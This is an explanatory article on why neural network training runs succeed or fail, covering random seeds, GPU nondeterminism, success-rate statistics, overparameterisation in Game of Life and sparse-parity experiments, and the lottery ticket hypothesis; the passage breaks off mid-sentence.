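# Why neural network training runs succeed or fail: chance, size, architecture and optimiser

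## What makes a training run a success, and where does chance come in?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function useful, for instance at labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. It starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. Because the starting weights and other parts of training are random, two runs with the same code, data and settings can end differently. The difference is usually slight, but sometimes one run works and the other never does.

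A *run* is one complete attempt at training a network. The *recipe* is everything people choose on purpose, including the architecture, the data and the settings. The *seed* is a number that starts a program's random number generator, and reusing it reproduces the same sequence of "random" choices. To find out how reliable a recipe is, researchers keep it fixed, change the seed, and count how many runs work.

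### What happens in a run

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds an offset, and passes the result through a simple function, very often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The number of units in a layer is the network's *width*, and the number of layers is its *depth*.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong the network currently is. This is the *loss*. For a language model it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The *gradient* is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. In one *step*, the program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient on them, and moves every weight the other way:

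new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the *learning rate*. If it is too small, the run uses up its computing budget before the loss falls much. If it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can go up. The *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The formula above is the simplest one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Adam is a popular alternative that rescales the change for each weight. An *epoch* is a full pass through the training data.

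The gradient gives only the downhill direction at the current point. Where a run ends up therefore depends on where it starts, and it may never reach a good solution even if one exists.

A *circuit* is a group of units and weights that together compute one particular function. *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (Springer and Kenyon, 2020) provides a small example, in which networks are trained to predict the next state of a grid of live and dead cells. A cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes or stays alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell is dead in the next round. The paper's smallest network has 25 weights. Two units each take a 3-by-3 patch of the grid as input, a third combines their outputs, and a fourth converts the result to "alive" or "dead".

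These weights can be set by hand. Let s be twice the number of live neighbours, plus one if the cell itself is alive. The cell should live exactly when s is 5, 6 or 7. The first unit computes s − 6 and the second 6 − s, both with negatives cut to zero, so their sum is the distance between s and 6. The third unit subtracts that distance from 1.5, and the result is positive only when the distance is 0 or 1. Springer and Kenyon had also found working weights by hand, yet training reached a solution from only 3 of 64 random starts.

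### Where the randomness comes from

Much of the randomness in training is deliberate. The starting weights have to differ because units that began as exact copies would receive identical gradients and stay identical. Programs also shuffle the data so that an accidental ordering doesn't affect the result. Many recipes use *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Image recipes often flip or crop each picture at random. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists initial weights, shuffling and dropout among the things a seed controls.

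Changing the order of a language model's training data can also slightly change the data itself. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 language models with new seeds. The software they used shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed produced sequences that appeared under no other seed.

Fixing the seed removes all of this randomness if every random number generator is seeded and the hardware stays the same. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of a widely used training library, gives separate instructions for seeding PyTorch, Python, the numerical library NumPy and the processes that load data. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics chip and an Apple one produce three different sequences from the same seed.

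Rounding can also make runs differ. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so nearly every addition rounds, and the result then depends on the order of the additions. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in ordinary single precision. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives zero, while doing the subtraction first gives the correct 10⁻⁶. A graphics chip (GPU) splits a long sum among many parallel workers and, in its fast mode, adds their partial results in whatever order they finish, which changes from run to run. When a run uses many GPUs, the order also depends on how the work is divided between them (*CertiSum*, 2026). No seed controls this order. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with everything else held constant were identical on an ordinary processor, but on a GPU their weights drifted apart within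 100 steps.

Engineers can force a fixed order of addition, but this slows the computation. Qiang and colleagues report that it reduces the speed of the gradient calculation for attention (the component that moves information between positions in a text), a heavy part of the computation, by up to 37.9%. They also report that industry increasingly accepts such slowdowns because exact repetition makes a failing run much easier to diagnose. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 as having a training system that is deterministic from end to end. Even then, exact repetition is normally guaranteed on only one type of machine. Donaghy and colleagues had to impose the same order of addition and the same rounding conventions on every type of chip before outsiders could check the steps of their run bit for bit.

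Errors in the last digit of a calculation can change a network's final accuracy about as much as different starting weights do. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, varying only that source. The standard deviation of the final accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, 0.22 when only the GPU's arithmetic varied, and 0.26 when everything varied at once. They then fixed everything and changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, which produced about as much spread. In one such pair, the two networks' accuracies differed by ten percentage points after three epochs, though both ended at about 90%.

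Training amplifies any difference between runs. The source of the difference hardly matters, but its timing may matter more. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied an image classifier at a chosen point in training, changed one copy slightly, once, and then trained both with identical randomness. A slight change to one weight at the very start was enough to send the copies to separate low-loss regions, with higher loss on the straight line between them. The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Summers and Dinneen had found that the early phase wasn't special, because accuracy varied nearly as much when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 epochs. But they left the randomness on for the rest of the run and measured the spread of scores rather than the distance between networks, so the two findings are probably compatible.

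A difference of a quarter of a point of accuracy isn't a failure. It is a nuisance for someone comparing two methods and irrelevant to most other people. Language models can be similarly steady by one measure but vary widely by another. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), repeat runs with the same nominal seed ended within 0.0029 of the originals in validation loss (the loss on text held back from training). *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even with the data order fixed, although their average skill at predicting text stayed fairly stable.

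Fixing the random seed makes a run's outcome repeatable, whether good or bad, but does not change the probability that the same training recipe will succeed with another seed.

### Three ways to fail

Some runs never learn the task. A user of PyTorch's forum described a typical case under the title *The same model with the same data sometimes works, sometimes not*. A two-class classifier reached about 90% accuracy on most seeds. On others it stayed at 50%, gave the same answer to every input, and its training loss never moved. The data and batches were identical in every run, and only the starting weights differed. When the user changed the number of units and layers, seed 3 began to work and seed 2 began to fail. A seed that works for one network won't necessarily work for another, because the same number produces unrelated starting weights in a network of a different shape.

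Other runs learn for a while and then go wrong. The loss has been falling, then suddenly jumps, which is called a *loss spike*. Many runs recover from one. If the loss climbs and does not come back down by itself, the run has *diverged*. Some runs fall between these two outcomes. Among 50 language-model runs, van der Wal and colleagues found two that finished training but whose final accuracy stood out from that of other runs of their size. These were also the only two runs with loss spikes.

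The remaining kind of failure is the hardest to notice, because the network scores well. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, the strings to accept had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, properly nested, and the strings to reject had unequal numbers. A network could therefore get everything right by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same sort. But when tested on strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, such as one that begins with a closing bracket, some networks rejected them and others accepted them. A few judged these strings by the first symbol alone, which they had not done on the familiar strings. The seed, depth and other settings all influenced which rule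 a network learned.

The same thing happens with real language. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Another test used sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. On that test, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

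Whether the models that learned to count brackets failed depends on which rule someone wanted them to learn, because counting works on their training data. No threshold on the ordinary score can detect this kind of failure. Detecting it requires a second test on which the intended rule and the alternatives give different answers.

### Success probability

The *success probability* of a recipe is the share of seeds that reach a stated score within a stated training budget:

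p = P(score reaches the threshold within the budget | recipe)

Changing the threshold or the training budget changes p, even for the same network. Springer and Kenyon had an unusually clear threshold, because a network that has learned the rule of their game makes no mistakes. They required perfect accuracy after one million training examples. Language models have no such natural threshold. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained a small one from nine seeds and judged five usable, with perplexities between 19.00 and 19.65 (perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next word, so lower is better). The other four ranged from 21.6 to 39.5. A cut-off of 20 gives five successes, 22 gives at least six, and 40 gives all nine.

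The choice of success threshold matters less when the results are *bimodal*, meaning they fall into two separate groups with little between them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. They found bimodal results at many network sizes and counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20%. If the gap between the groups was wide enough, a somewhat different threshold would have given nearly the same count.

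A larger training budget can greatly reduce the spread between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a standard deviation in test accuracy of 1.33 percentage points after one epoch of training and 0.45 after four. If only some runs reach a threshold after short training, nearly all of them may reach it after longer training. If success means reaching the score at any point, a larger budget can only raise p. If it means having the score at the end, p can also fall, because some runs deteriorate late in training. Oskin judged the finished models for this reason, having seen that a run can look good midway and end up useless.

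Nobody observes p directly. What an experiment yields is k successes in n runs, and when n is small many values of p fit the count. The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives a range for them:

(k + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 )

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, and intervals built this way contain the true p in about 95% of experiments. With k = 5 and n = 9, the interval is centred at 0.54 and has a half-width of 0.27. Five successes in nine are therefore compatible with Oskin's recipe having a success probability as low as 27% or as high as 81%. Even nine successes in nine would leave the lower end at about 70%.

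For 3 in 64 the interval runs from about 1.6% to 13%. This is narrower in percentage points, but the top is about eight times the bottom, a large difference to anyone paying for the runs. The simpler textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is a poor choice for rare successes because it can extend below zero, as it would slightly here. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many runs, which may take an afternoon with a small network but is usually not feasible with a large language model.

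A low p is less of an obstacle for someone who needs only one good network and can afford several attempts. A single run fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and five runs, this comes to 83%. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so one run's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Runs that use the same recipe with fresh seeds come close to that, but runs that share a data order or a faulty machine may fail together. The formula also assumes that p is known. If 0.3 is a rough estimate from a handful of runs, the 83% is no more reliable than that estimate.

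## How much larger than the smallest sufficient network must a network be?

For most tasks, nobody knows the smallest sufficient network, so nobody can say how oversized the networks in use are. Conway's Game of Life is an exception. The smallest network in an experiment by Springer and Kenyon had 25 weights and learned the game from only 3 of 64 random starts. They then made the network larger and counted the successful starts again.

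### A task with a known minimum

The four units of the smallest network are *filters*. Each reads one small patch of the grid at a time and uses the same weights at every position. Two of them read 3-by-3 patches and have nine weights and an offset each, or 20 numbers together. The third has two weights and an offset, and the final one has one weight and an offset. The network has 25 weights in total, counting the offsets.

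Springer and Kenyon's own hand-made weights work differently from the solution described earlier, which measures a distance from 6. Let N be the number of live neighbours, and let c be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if not. The first filter computes N + c/10 − 3 and the second computes N + c − 2, and both replace negative results with zero. The third subtracts ten times the first filter's output from the second's. With four or more live neighbours the result is negative, so the cell is dead at the next step. With three the result is exactly 1 whether or not the cell was alive, and with two it is 1 only if the cell was alive.

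So training doesn't have to find one exact setting of the 25 weights, because at least two quite different settings solve the task. There are many more, since swapping the first two filters doesn't change the network's output, and neither does doubling a filter's weights while halving the weight applied to its output.

To predict n steps ahead, Springer and Kenyon stack n copies of the first two layers and keep one final unit, which gives 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 weights. This is the minimum only for conventional networks of this type. A reviewer pointed out that a single 3-by-3 filter is enough if the network is allowed to add the filter's output to the original cell and apply a step function.

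### Success by size

A network is *m times overcomplete* if it has m times as many filters as the smallest sufficient network in every layer except the last. Springer and Kenyon trained 64 copies of each size, for one to five steps and for m from 1 to 24, leaving out some combinations to save computing time. They used the Adam optimiser and trained every network on up to a million random boards of 32 by 32 cells, counting a run as successful only if it reached perfect accuracy.

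The number of weights grows faster than m, because each filter reads every filter in the layer before it. For standard layers of this kind the count is

weights = 2m² + 22m + 1 + (n − 1)(20m² + 3m)

A one-step network that is 3 times overcomplete therefore has 85 weights, 3.4 times the minimum.

| Steps predicted | Smallest network | Successes at that size | Size at which over half the runs succeeded |
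|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 weights | 3 of 64 | 3 times overcomplete (85 weights) |
| 2 | 48 weights | 0 of 64 | 4 times overcomplete (453 weights) |
| 3 | 71 weights | 0 of 64 | not reached at 24 times (24,865 weights) |
| 4 | 94 weights | 0 of 64 | not reached at 24 times (36,457 weights) |
| 5 | 117 weights | 0 of 64 | not reached at 24 times (48,049 weights) |

The two-step network needed more than nine times the minimum number of weights. For three steps, about 350 times the minimum was still not enough to give training an even chance of success.

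By the Wilson formula, a zero in the table (no successes in 64 runs) is compatible with a success probability of up to 5.7%, and 3 successes in 64 runs are compatible with one as low as 1.6%. These counts alone therefore don't show that the smallest two-step network is harder to train than the smallest one-step network.

Among the most overcomplete networks, those predicting four steps did better than those predicting three, and those predicting five did about as well as those predicting three. Springer and Kenyon had expected each extra step to make the task harder. They suggest that noise or a quirk of the data may be responsible, or that the task may be about equally hard from three steps on. A quirk of the data is plausible because all 64 networks of a given size trained on the same stream of boards, so an unhelpful stream would have hurt them all. An interval that assumes independent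 runs would not reveal this.

The required size might also have been smaller if the fixed budget of training examples had been larger. Among the runs that succeeded, those predicting more steps took much longer to do so. Some failed runs were stuck predicting that every cell would be dead whatever the input, but others may just have run out of examples.

### Fragile starts and helpful data

Springer and Kenyon next took one successful set of starting weights for the smallest network and changed it slightly, training 128 runs for each kind of change. Flipping the sign of one randomly chosen weight made about 20% of the runs fail. The success rate fell below half only after four to six flips. Adding a random number between −0.25 and 0.25 to every weight made about 36% fail.

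They present this as extreme sensitivity, which is true relative to the undamaged start. But a new random start fails about 95% of the time, so a damaged lucky start is still far better. This suggests that good starts lie in regions of some size rather than at isolated points, though the test covered the area around only one good start. Flipping one sign in the *finished* solution and training again was much worse. About 90% of those runs failed, so a nearly correct network was hardly a better start than a random one.

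The training data changed the odds as well. In the main experiment the share of live cells varied from board to board. When Springer and Kenyon fixed it at 35%, the smallest network succeeded in 14% of 128 runs, about twice the rate at 40% and three times the rate at 30%. Their explanation is that the network needs to see many cells that will be alive in the next round. If each cell is alive with probability d, then away from the edges the chance that a cell is alive one step later is

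56d³(1 − d)⁵ + 28d³(1 − d)⁶

The first term covers cells with exactly three live neighbours, and the second covers live cells with exactly two. The sum peaks at d ≈ 0.36, close to the 0.38 that Springer and Kenyon give. The same peak appeared more weakly in networks twice the size, which makes the peak more believable. Its exact position is less certain because the 95% intervals for 35% and 40% overlap.

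If data can triple the success rate at a fixed size, the need for a network "3 times overcomplete" can't be a property of the game alone. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (Bibin and Dereventsov, 2024) gives much clearer evidence of this. It used the smallest network without its final unit (23 weights), boards with 38% live cells, up to 10,000 epochs of training and the best of seven learning rates. With Adam, 24 of 100 starts succeeded. Replacing the cut at zero in the first layer with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, raised this to 89. In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026), all 128 runs succeeded at the smallest size with a quadratic function whose coefficients were trained along with the weights.

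Learning two steps remained harder. Bibin and Dereventsov's smallest two-step network succeeded from 2 of 100 starts with ReLU and 15 of 100 with tanh. Training the tanh version on a single board, which they had filled by hand with informative patterns, raised its successes to 68. None of their runs succeeded at three or more steps. Better training recipes therefore reduced the need for extra size, but only on the easier versions of the task.

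### Training along only some directions

Size can also be limited in another way, by keeping a large network and restricting how its weights may move. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, did this with three small image classifiers of roughly 20,000 to 270,000 weights. If a network has D weights and starts at w₀, its weights during training are

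w = w₀ + Aθ

Here A is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and training adjusts only the d numbers in θ. With d = 1, training can move the network's parameters only along a line through their starting point. A larger d gives them more directions to move in.

As d grew, the share of runs that reached a given accuracy went from 0 to 1 over a narrow range. This threshold was a small fraction of D. It rose with the required accuracy and, at high accuracies, was lower if the network had first trained normally for a few steps. When Larsen and colleagues took the directions from an earlier full training run instead of choosing them at random, 20 to 60 directions were enough to match the full network. The measured probabilities are coarse because each setting had ten runs for the smallest classifier and only three for the largest.

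Geometry explains the sharp change. In three-dimensional space, two planes through the same point always share a whole line, while a random line and a plane through that point normally share nothing else. In D dimensions, two random flat spaces through a common point meet elsewhere only if their dimensions add up to more than D. The set of weights with low loss isn't flat, but a 1988 result called Gordon's escape theorem extends the rule to such sets. It requires projecting the set onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting point. The *Gaussian width* of this projection, written ω, measures how far it extends on average in random directions, and ω² plays the part of a dimension. The threshold is then

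d* = D − ω²

A random slice of weight space almost certainly misses the low-loss set when the slice's dimension is well below d*, and almost certainly hits it when the dimension is well above d*. Strictly, the second claim is about the set with its dents filled in. Larsen and colleagues compare this to looking into the night sky in a random direction, where the chance of seeing the moon rises as the moon gets closer. Similarly, starting nearer to the low-loss set makes ω larger and the threshold lower.

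For a bowl-shaped loss, Larsen and colleagues give an approximate lower bound:

ω² ≳ Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

R is the distance from the start to the bottom, and rᵢ is how far the low-loss set extends in direction i. A direction in which the loss rises gently has a large rᵢ and adds nearly 1 to the sum, while a steep direction adds almost nothing. The threshold is therefore roughly the number of steep directions. In a simulated bowl where half the directions were steep and half were gentle, runs began to succeed at about D/2, as this predicts.

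The theorem concerns whether a slice contains a solution, not whether an optimiser would reach it. A run far below the threshold fails because its slice contains no solution. The smallest Life network certainly has solutions, but Adam nearly always fails to find them.

### Being able to represent a solution and being able to find it

A network can *represent* a function if some setting of its weights computes it. Training *finds* the function if it reaches such a setting from a random start. Training can fail to find a function that the network can represent. A larger network can fix this, but the extra size needed varies enormously.

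Sometimes two extra units are enough. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, trained one small network to imitate another, so they knew the smallest sufficient size exactly. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes up to 20 units. When both networks had the same size and at least six units, many runs got stuck in a *local minimum*, a point where every small change raises the loss although better solutions exist elsewhere. This happened more often with larger pairs. One extra unit made it much rarer, and with two extra units no run got stuck, which puts the failure probability for each combination below about 0.4%. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape of Shallow ReLU* (2020) proves that splitting one unit into two turns such a minimum into a point where some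 small change lowers the loss.

For addition, the answer depends on which network is taken as the smallest. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers. In spring 2026 the record was 10 weights for a network with weights set by hand and 62 for a trained one. In *MicroAdder* (2026), Zarechnev and Claude, an AI model, got a trained network down to 57 weights. They compared it with a hand-made network of 40 weights and concluded that having to find the solution by training makes the network 1.43 times as large. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI research agent designed an adder with 5 weights, which makes the 57-weight network more than 11 times as large as the smallest. These networks differ in structure, and the contest counts shared weights once and ignores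 fixed components, so neither ratio measures the effect of size alone.

Zarechnev and Claude also saw the success rate rise with almost no change in network size. With a 75-weight version, about 1 in 10 seeds had worked. They then included many more long chains of carried digits in the training examples and phased these out on a fixed schedule. With this change, all three seeds they tried at 74 weights worked. Three runs is a small sample, but three successes would be very unlikely at the old rate.

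For some functions, no amount of extra size guarantees success. The *parity* of a selection of bits is whether an odd number of them are ones. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that networks whose width is proportional to the number of bits can represent the parity of every possible selection, but gradient descent cannot learn all of these functions in a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits. The same limit applies to any larger class of networks that includes these. The result concerns the worst case and gradients computed on all the data at once, and most functions that people care about may be far easier to learn.

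Networks must be larger than the smallest sufficient one partly because of gradient descent itself. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) replaced it with a search that repeatedly reconciles two constraints: each unit must satisfy its own rule, and connected units must have matching values for what passes between them. They tested whether the search could reconstruct five-layer logic circuits from examples. With enough examples, its accuracy on new inputs was approaching 100%, while a gradient-trained network showed no sign of doing so over the same million steps. They describe their gradient-trained network as only a baseline, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

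### Larger tasks

The ratio varies too much between tasks to generalise, although Springer and Kenyon suggest that their result may extend to "virtually every other application of machine learning". Two extra units were enough for Safran and Shamir. A network 3 times overcomplete was enough for one step of Life under one recipe, but 24 times was too little for three steps. The ratio can't be calculated for recognising images or writing text, because the smallest sufficient network for those tasks isn't known.

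The finding that training becomes unreliable below a certain size generalises better. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units each. On a set of 369 kinds of handwritten symbols, networks with more than about 300 units per layer trained stably. Medium-sized networks improved for a while and then diverged, and the smallest never got beyond poor solutions. The threshold is specific to that data and architecture, and on ordinary handwritten digits no network diverged. Jesus and colleagues attribute the divergence to steps that overshoot, so the threshold probably also depends on the learning rate, which was 0.1 throughout.

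They never saw a network reach a good solution far from its starting weights. In one test they set some starting weights to zero so that the rest formed the letter "a", and in a network with 512 units per layer the letter was still visible after 1,000 epochs. If training searches only near the starting weights, a network can fail to learn a task it is large enough to represent, whether the task involves real images or Life. Even many failed runs therefore don't prove that a network is too small for its task, though a single successful run proves that it is large enough.

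## Why do wider networks succeed more often?

Networks learned the Game of Life from more of their random starts when they had more filters than the task required. One explanation is that a wider network searches more starting points in parallel. Each unit starts with its own random weights, so a wider layer is more likely to include the few good sets of weights that training may need. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved a version of this for one simple task and tested it in about 200,000 training runs.

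### A task with no partial credit

The task is *sparse parity*. A light bulb depends on k of n switches, and flipping any one of those k always changes whether the bulb is on. The network is trained on random settings of all n switches, each labelled with the bulb's state, and must learn to predict that state. The label is the parity of the k switches' settings, but the training data doesn't identify which switches those are.

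With 50 switches, of which 3 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets. A guess with two right switches and one wrong one predicts the bulb no better than a coin toss, because the switch it leaves out is on in a random half of the examples and reverses the bulb each time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write the settings as +1 and −1, so that the parity of a set S is the product of its settings, χ_S(x). Over random settings x,

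average of χ_S(x) · χ_S′(x) = 1 if S and S′ are the same set, and 0 otherwise

A learner therefore can't improve its guess one switch at a time. Its accuracy stays at 50% until every switch is right.

Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right one, but finding it is hard. If the data has no errors, treating the examples as simultaneous equations gives a fast solution. Researchers believe that no fast method exists once even a small share of the answers are wrong. Gradient descent can't solve the equations because it works from averages over many examples.

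### Weights, steps, data and luck

Edelman and colleagues prove a limit on what gradient descent can do here. Suppose that

rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½ × (n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of possible sets of switches. Then there is at least one parity for which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the first T steps of training don't depend on the right answer at all.

Here, r is the number of weights and T is the number of steps. The gradient precision τ is the size of the error in each entry of the gradient, so a smaller τ means a more precise gradient. Roughly 1/τ² examples are enough to achieve a precision of τ. The variable δ represents luck and is the highest success probability that the limit allows.

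The proof bounds how much the gradients depend on the right set. In one gradient entry, the square of the part that depends on this set is at most 1/(n choose k) when averaged over all the parities, because no two parities correlate. Summed over all r entries and T steps, the bound is rT/(n choose k). If that is small compared with τ²δ, then for some parity the errors hide this part of the gradient in nearly every run. The theorem assumes errors of the least helpful kind, so real training may do better.

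If we replace 1/τ² with the number of examples, m, the inequality limits the success probability to about 2rTm/(n choose k). Doubling the number of weights, steps or examples doubles this limit. A plain search through the sets involves the same trade-off. Checking them one after another takes many steps, checking them all at once takes many weights, and checking only a random sample saves both but may miss the right set.

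The limit doesn't matter for small problems. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets, and a network with 5,000 weights passes half that number at its second step. With n = 200 and k = 10 there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ sets, and the limit is serious. Getting past it doesn't guarantee success, so a separate argument is needed to show that ordinary training can use extra width to improve the chance of success.

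### Lucky neurons

For that argument, Edelman and colleagues start each hidden unit with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the others. A unit is a *lucky neuron* if its s inputs include all k switches that matter. The chance of this is

(n − k choose s − k) / (n choose s) ≈ (s/n)ᵏ

A lucky neuron's advantage appears in its first gradient. For each input switch, the relevant part of the gradient is the average of the bulb's state times the switch's setting, over the examples in which the neuron is active. Multiplying by the setting of a switch that matters cancels that switch and leaves a parity of k − 1 switches, while multiplying by any other switch's setting gives a parity of k + 1. The neuron is active when most of its s inputs are on, and for even k this correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. The right inputs therefore get larger gradients than the wrong ones,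 by a factor of at least s/4k. A neuron that lacks two or more of the right inputs gets no signal on average.

Suppose n = 50, s = 10 and k = 3. The approximation gives each neuron a (10/50)³ = 0.008 chance of being lucky. Because the neurons start independently, the formula for at least one success in several runs also applies to them. The chance of at least one lucky neuron is about 55% at width 100 and over 99.9% at width 1,000. The exact count gives 0.0061 per neuron, which lowers these figures to 46% and 99.8%.

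One lucky neuron isn't enough, because computing the parity of three bits takes at least three units of this type. If all three had to start lucky, the chance of a network having enough lucky neurons would be about 2% at width 100 and about 94% at width 1,000. The proof covers only even k, so these numbers illustrate the counting argument and don't predict the success rate of real runs.

Choosing a smaller s makes lucky neurons rarer, but each one needs fewer examples, on the order of sᵏ⁻¹ instead of nᵏ⁻¹. Width can therefore replace data. If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width needed for a 99% success probability doesn't grow with n, but the number of examples grows as nᵏ⁺¹. If s stays fixed while n grows, about n² log n examples are enough, but the width must grow as nᵏ.

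### What the runs showed

The experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 100,000 units. The task had 50 to 300 switches, of which 3 or 4 mattered, and the training sets ranged from 100 to a million examples. Edelman and colleagues trained 50 networks in each setting and counted a run as successful if its error on new examples fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

Success rates rose with width throughout, apart from dips too small to distinguish from noise with 50 runs. With some data sets, widening the layer alone raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Chance can't explain this change, because by the Wilson formula, 0 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a success probability of at most 7%, and 50 successes with one of at least 93%.

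More data sometimes lowered the success rate. As the data set grew, some networks went from failing to succeeding, back to failing, and then to succeeding again. Edelman and colleagues do not try to explain this. They found that the data sizes at which it happened depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and that the effect disappeared in wider networks.

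All the networks used the same learning rate and weight decay, chosen to work well at width 10,000. The learning rate generally has to change with width, so the narrow networks might have done better with a different one. Parity needs only one hidden layer, so extra width may not help on a task that needs more layers.

The theory matches the experiments only loosely. Some networks started with the usual weights on every input, and no proof covers that case. In the others, each unit started with just two inputs, fewer than k, the number of switches that mattered, so no unit could start with all of them. A partial proof covers this case. If both of a unit's inputs matter, it needs only k − 2 more.

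Edelman and colleagues looked for the lucky units directly in a smaller test. They trained a network of 100 units on a parity of 5 switches out of 50, then took the 5 units with the largest final weights, reset them to their starting weights and trained them alone. These 5 units learned quickly, while most sets of 5 units with new random weights did not. This is good evidence that a few units had started with an advantage, though it comes from one small network.

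The search account works less well when data is unlimited. Barak and colleagues gave networks fresh examples at every step and measured how long a million runs took to succeed. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of these runs finished much earlier than the typical one. The weights on the right inputs were growing slowly and steadily, though this progress didn't show in the loss. Very wide networks were hardly faster than moderately wide ones, probably because with enough data even an ordinary unit receives a usable signal, so lucky ones matter less. The starting weights still affected the time to success, far more than the data order did.

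### The lottery ticket hypothesis

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) popularised the idea that large networks succeed because they contain lucky parts. Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed the weights that had ended up smallest, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and trained this smaller network alone. On small image tasks, networks with 10–20% of the original weights, or fewer, matched the full network's accuracy. They called these networks *winning tickets*. With new random starting weights, the same small networks learned more slowly and less well.

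"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" proposes that a large, randomly initialised network contains a winning ticket, a smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. The paper also conjectures, without testing it, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets. Only this conjecture would explain why width helps.

The Game of Life results allow a rough check of the conjecture. A one-step network that is 3 times overcomplete has room for three separate copies of the smallest network. If each copy had the smallest network's 3-in-64 chance of success, about 13% of runs would succeed. But training can also combine filters from different copies. There are 45 ways to choose two of the six first-layer filters and one of the three in the next layer, and 45 independent chances would give 88%. Over half of the runs at that size succeeded,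 far more than separate copies would explain. The 45 combinations share filters and so aren't independent, and the 3-in-64 rate is very uncertain, but the result fits the conjecture.

In larger networks, the luck doesn't lie in the starting weights alone, which complicates the lottery ticket hypothesis. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) found that resetting to the starting weights no longer worked in these networks. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the supposed ticket scored 2.4 percentage points below the full network and only 0.6 above a randomly pruned one. Resetting to weights from early in training did work. By then, the ticket had become stable, meaning that copies trained with different data orders ended in the same low-loss region.

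Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, raised a more basic objection. They found that a ticket learns almost the same solution as the trained and pruned network it came from. The choice of which weights to keep already contains information from a completed training run. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, used a more stable training method to reset large networks to their starting weights, but concluded that nobody could have found these tickets without training the full network first. A ticket therefore doesn't show that the original run succeeded by finding a lucky part. The parity test is less open to this objection because it kept or removed whole units without changing their starting weights.

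Later work made the exact starting values look less important:

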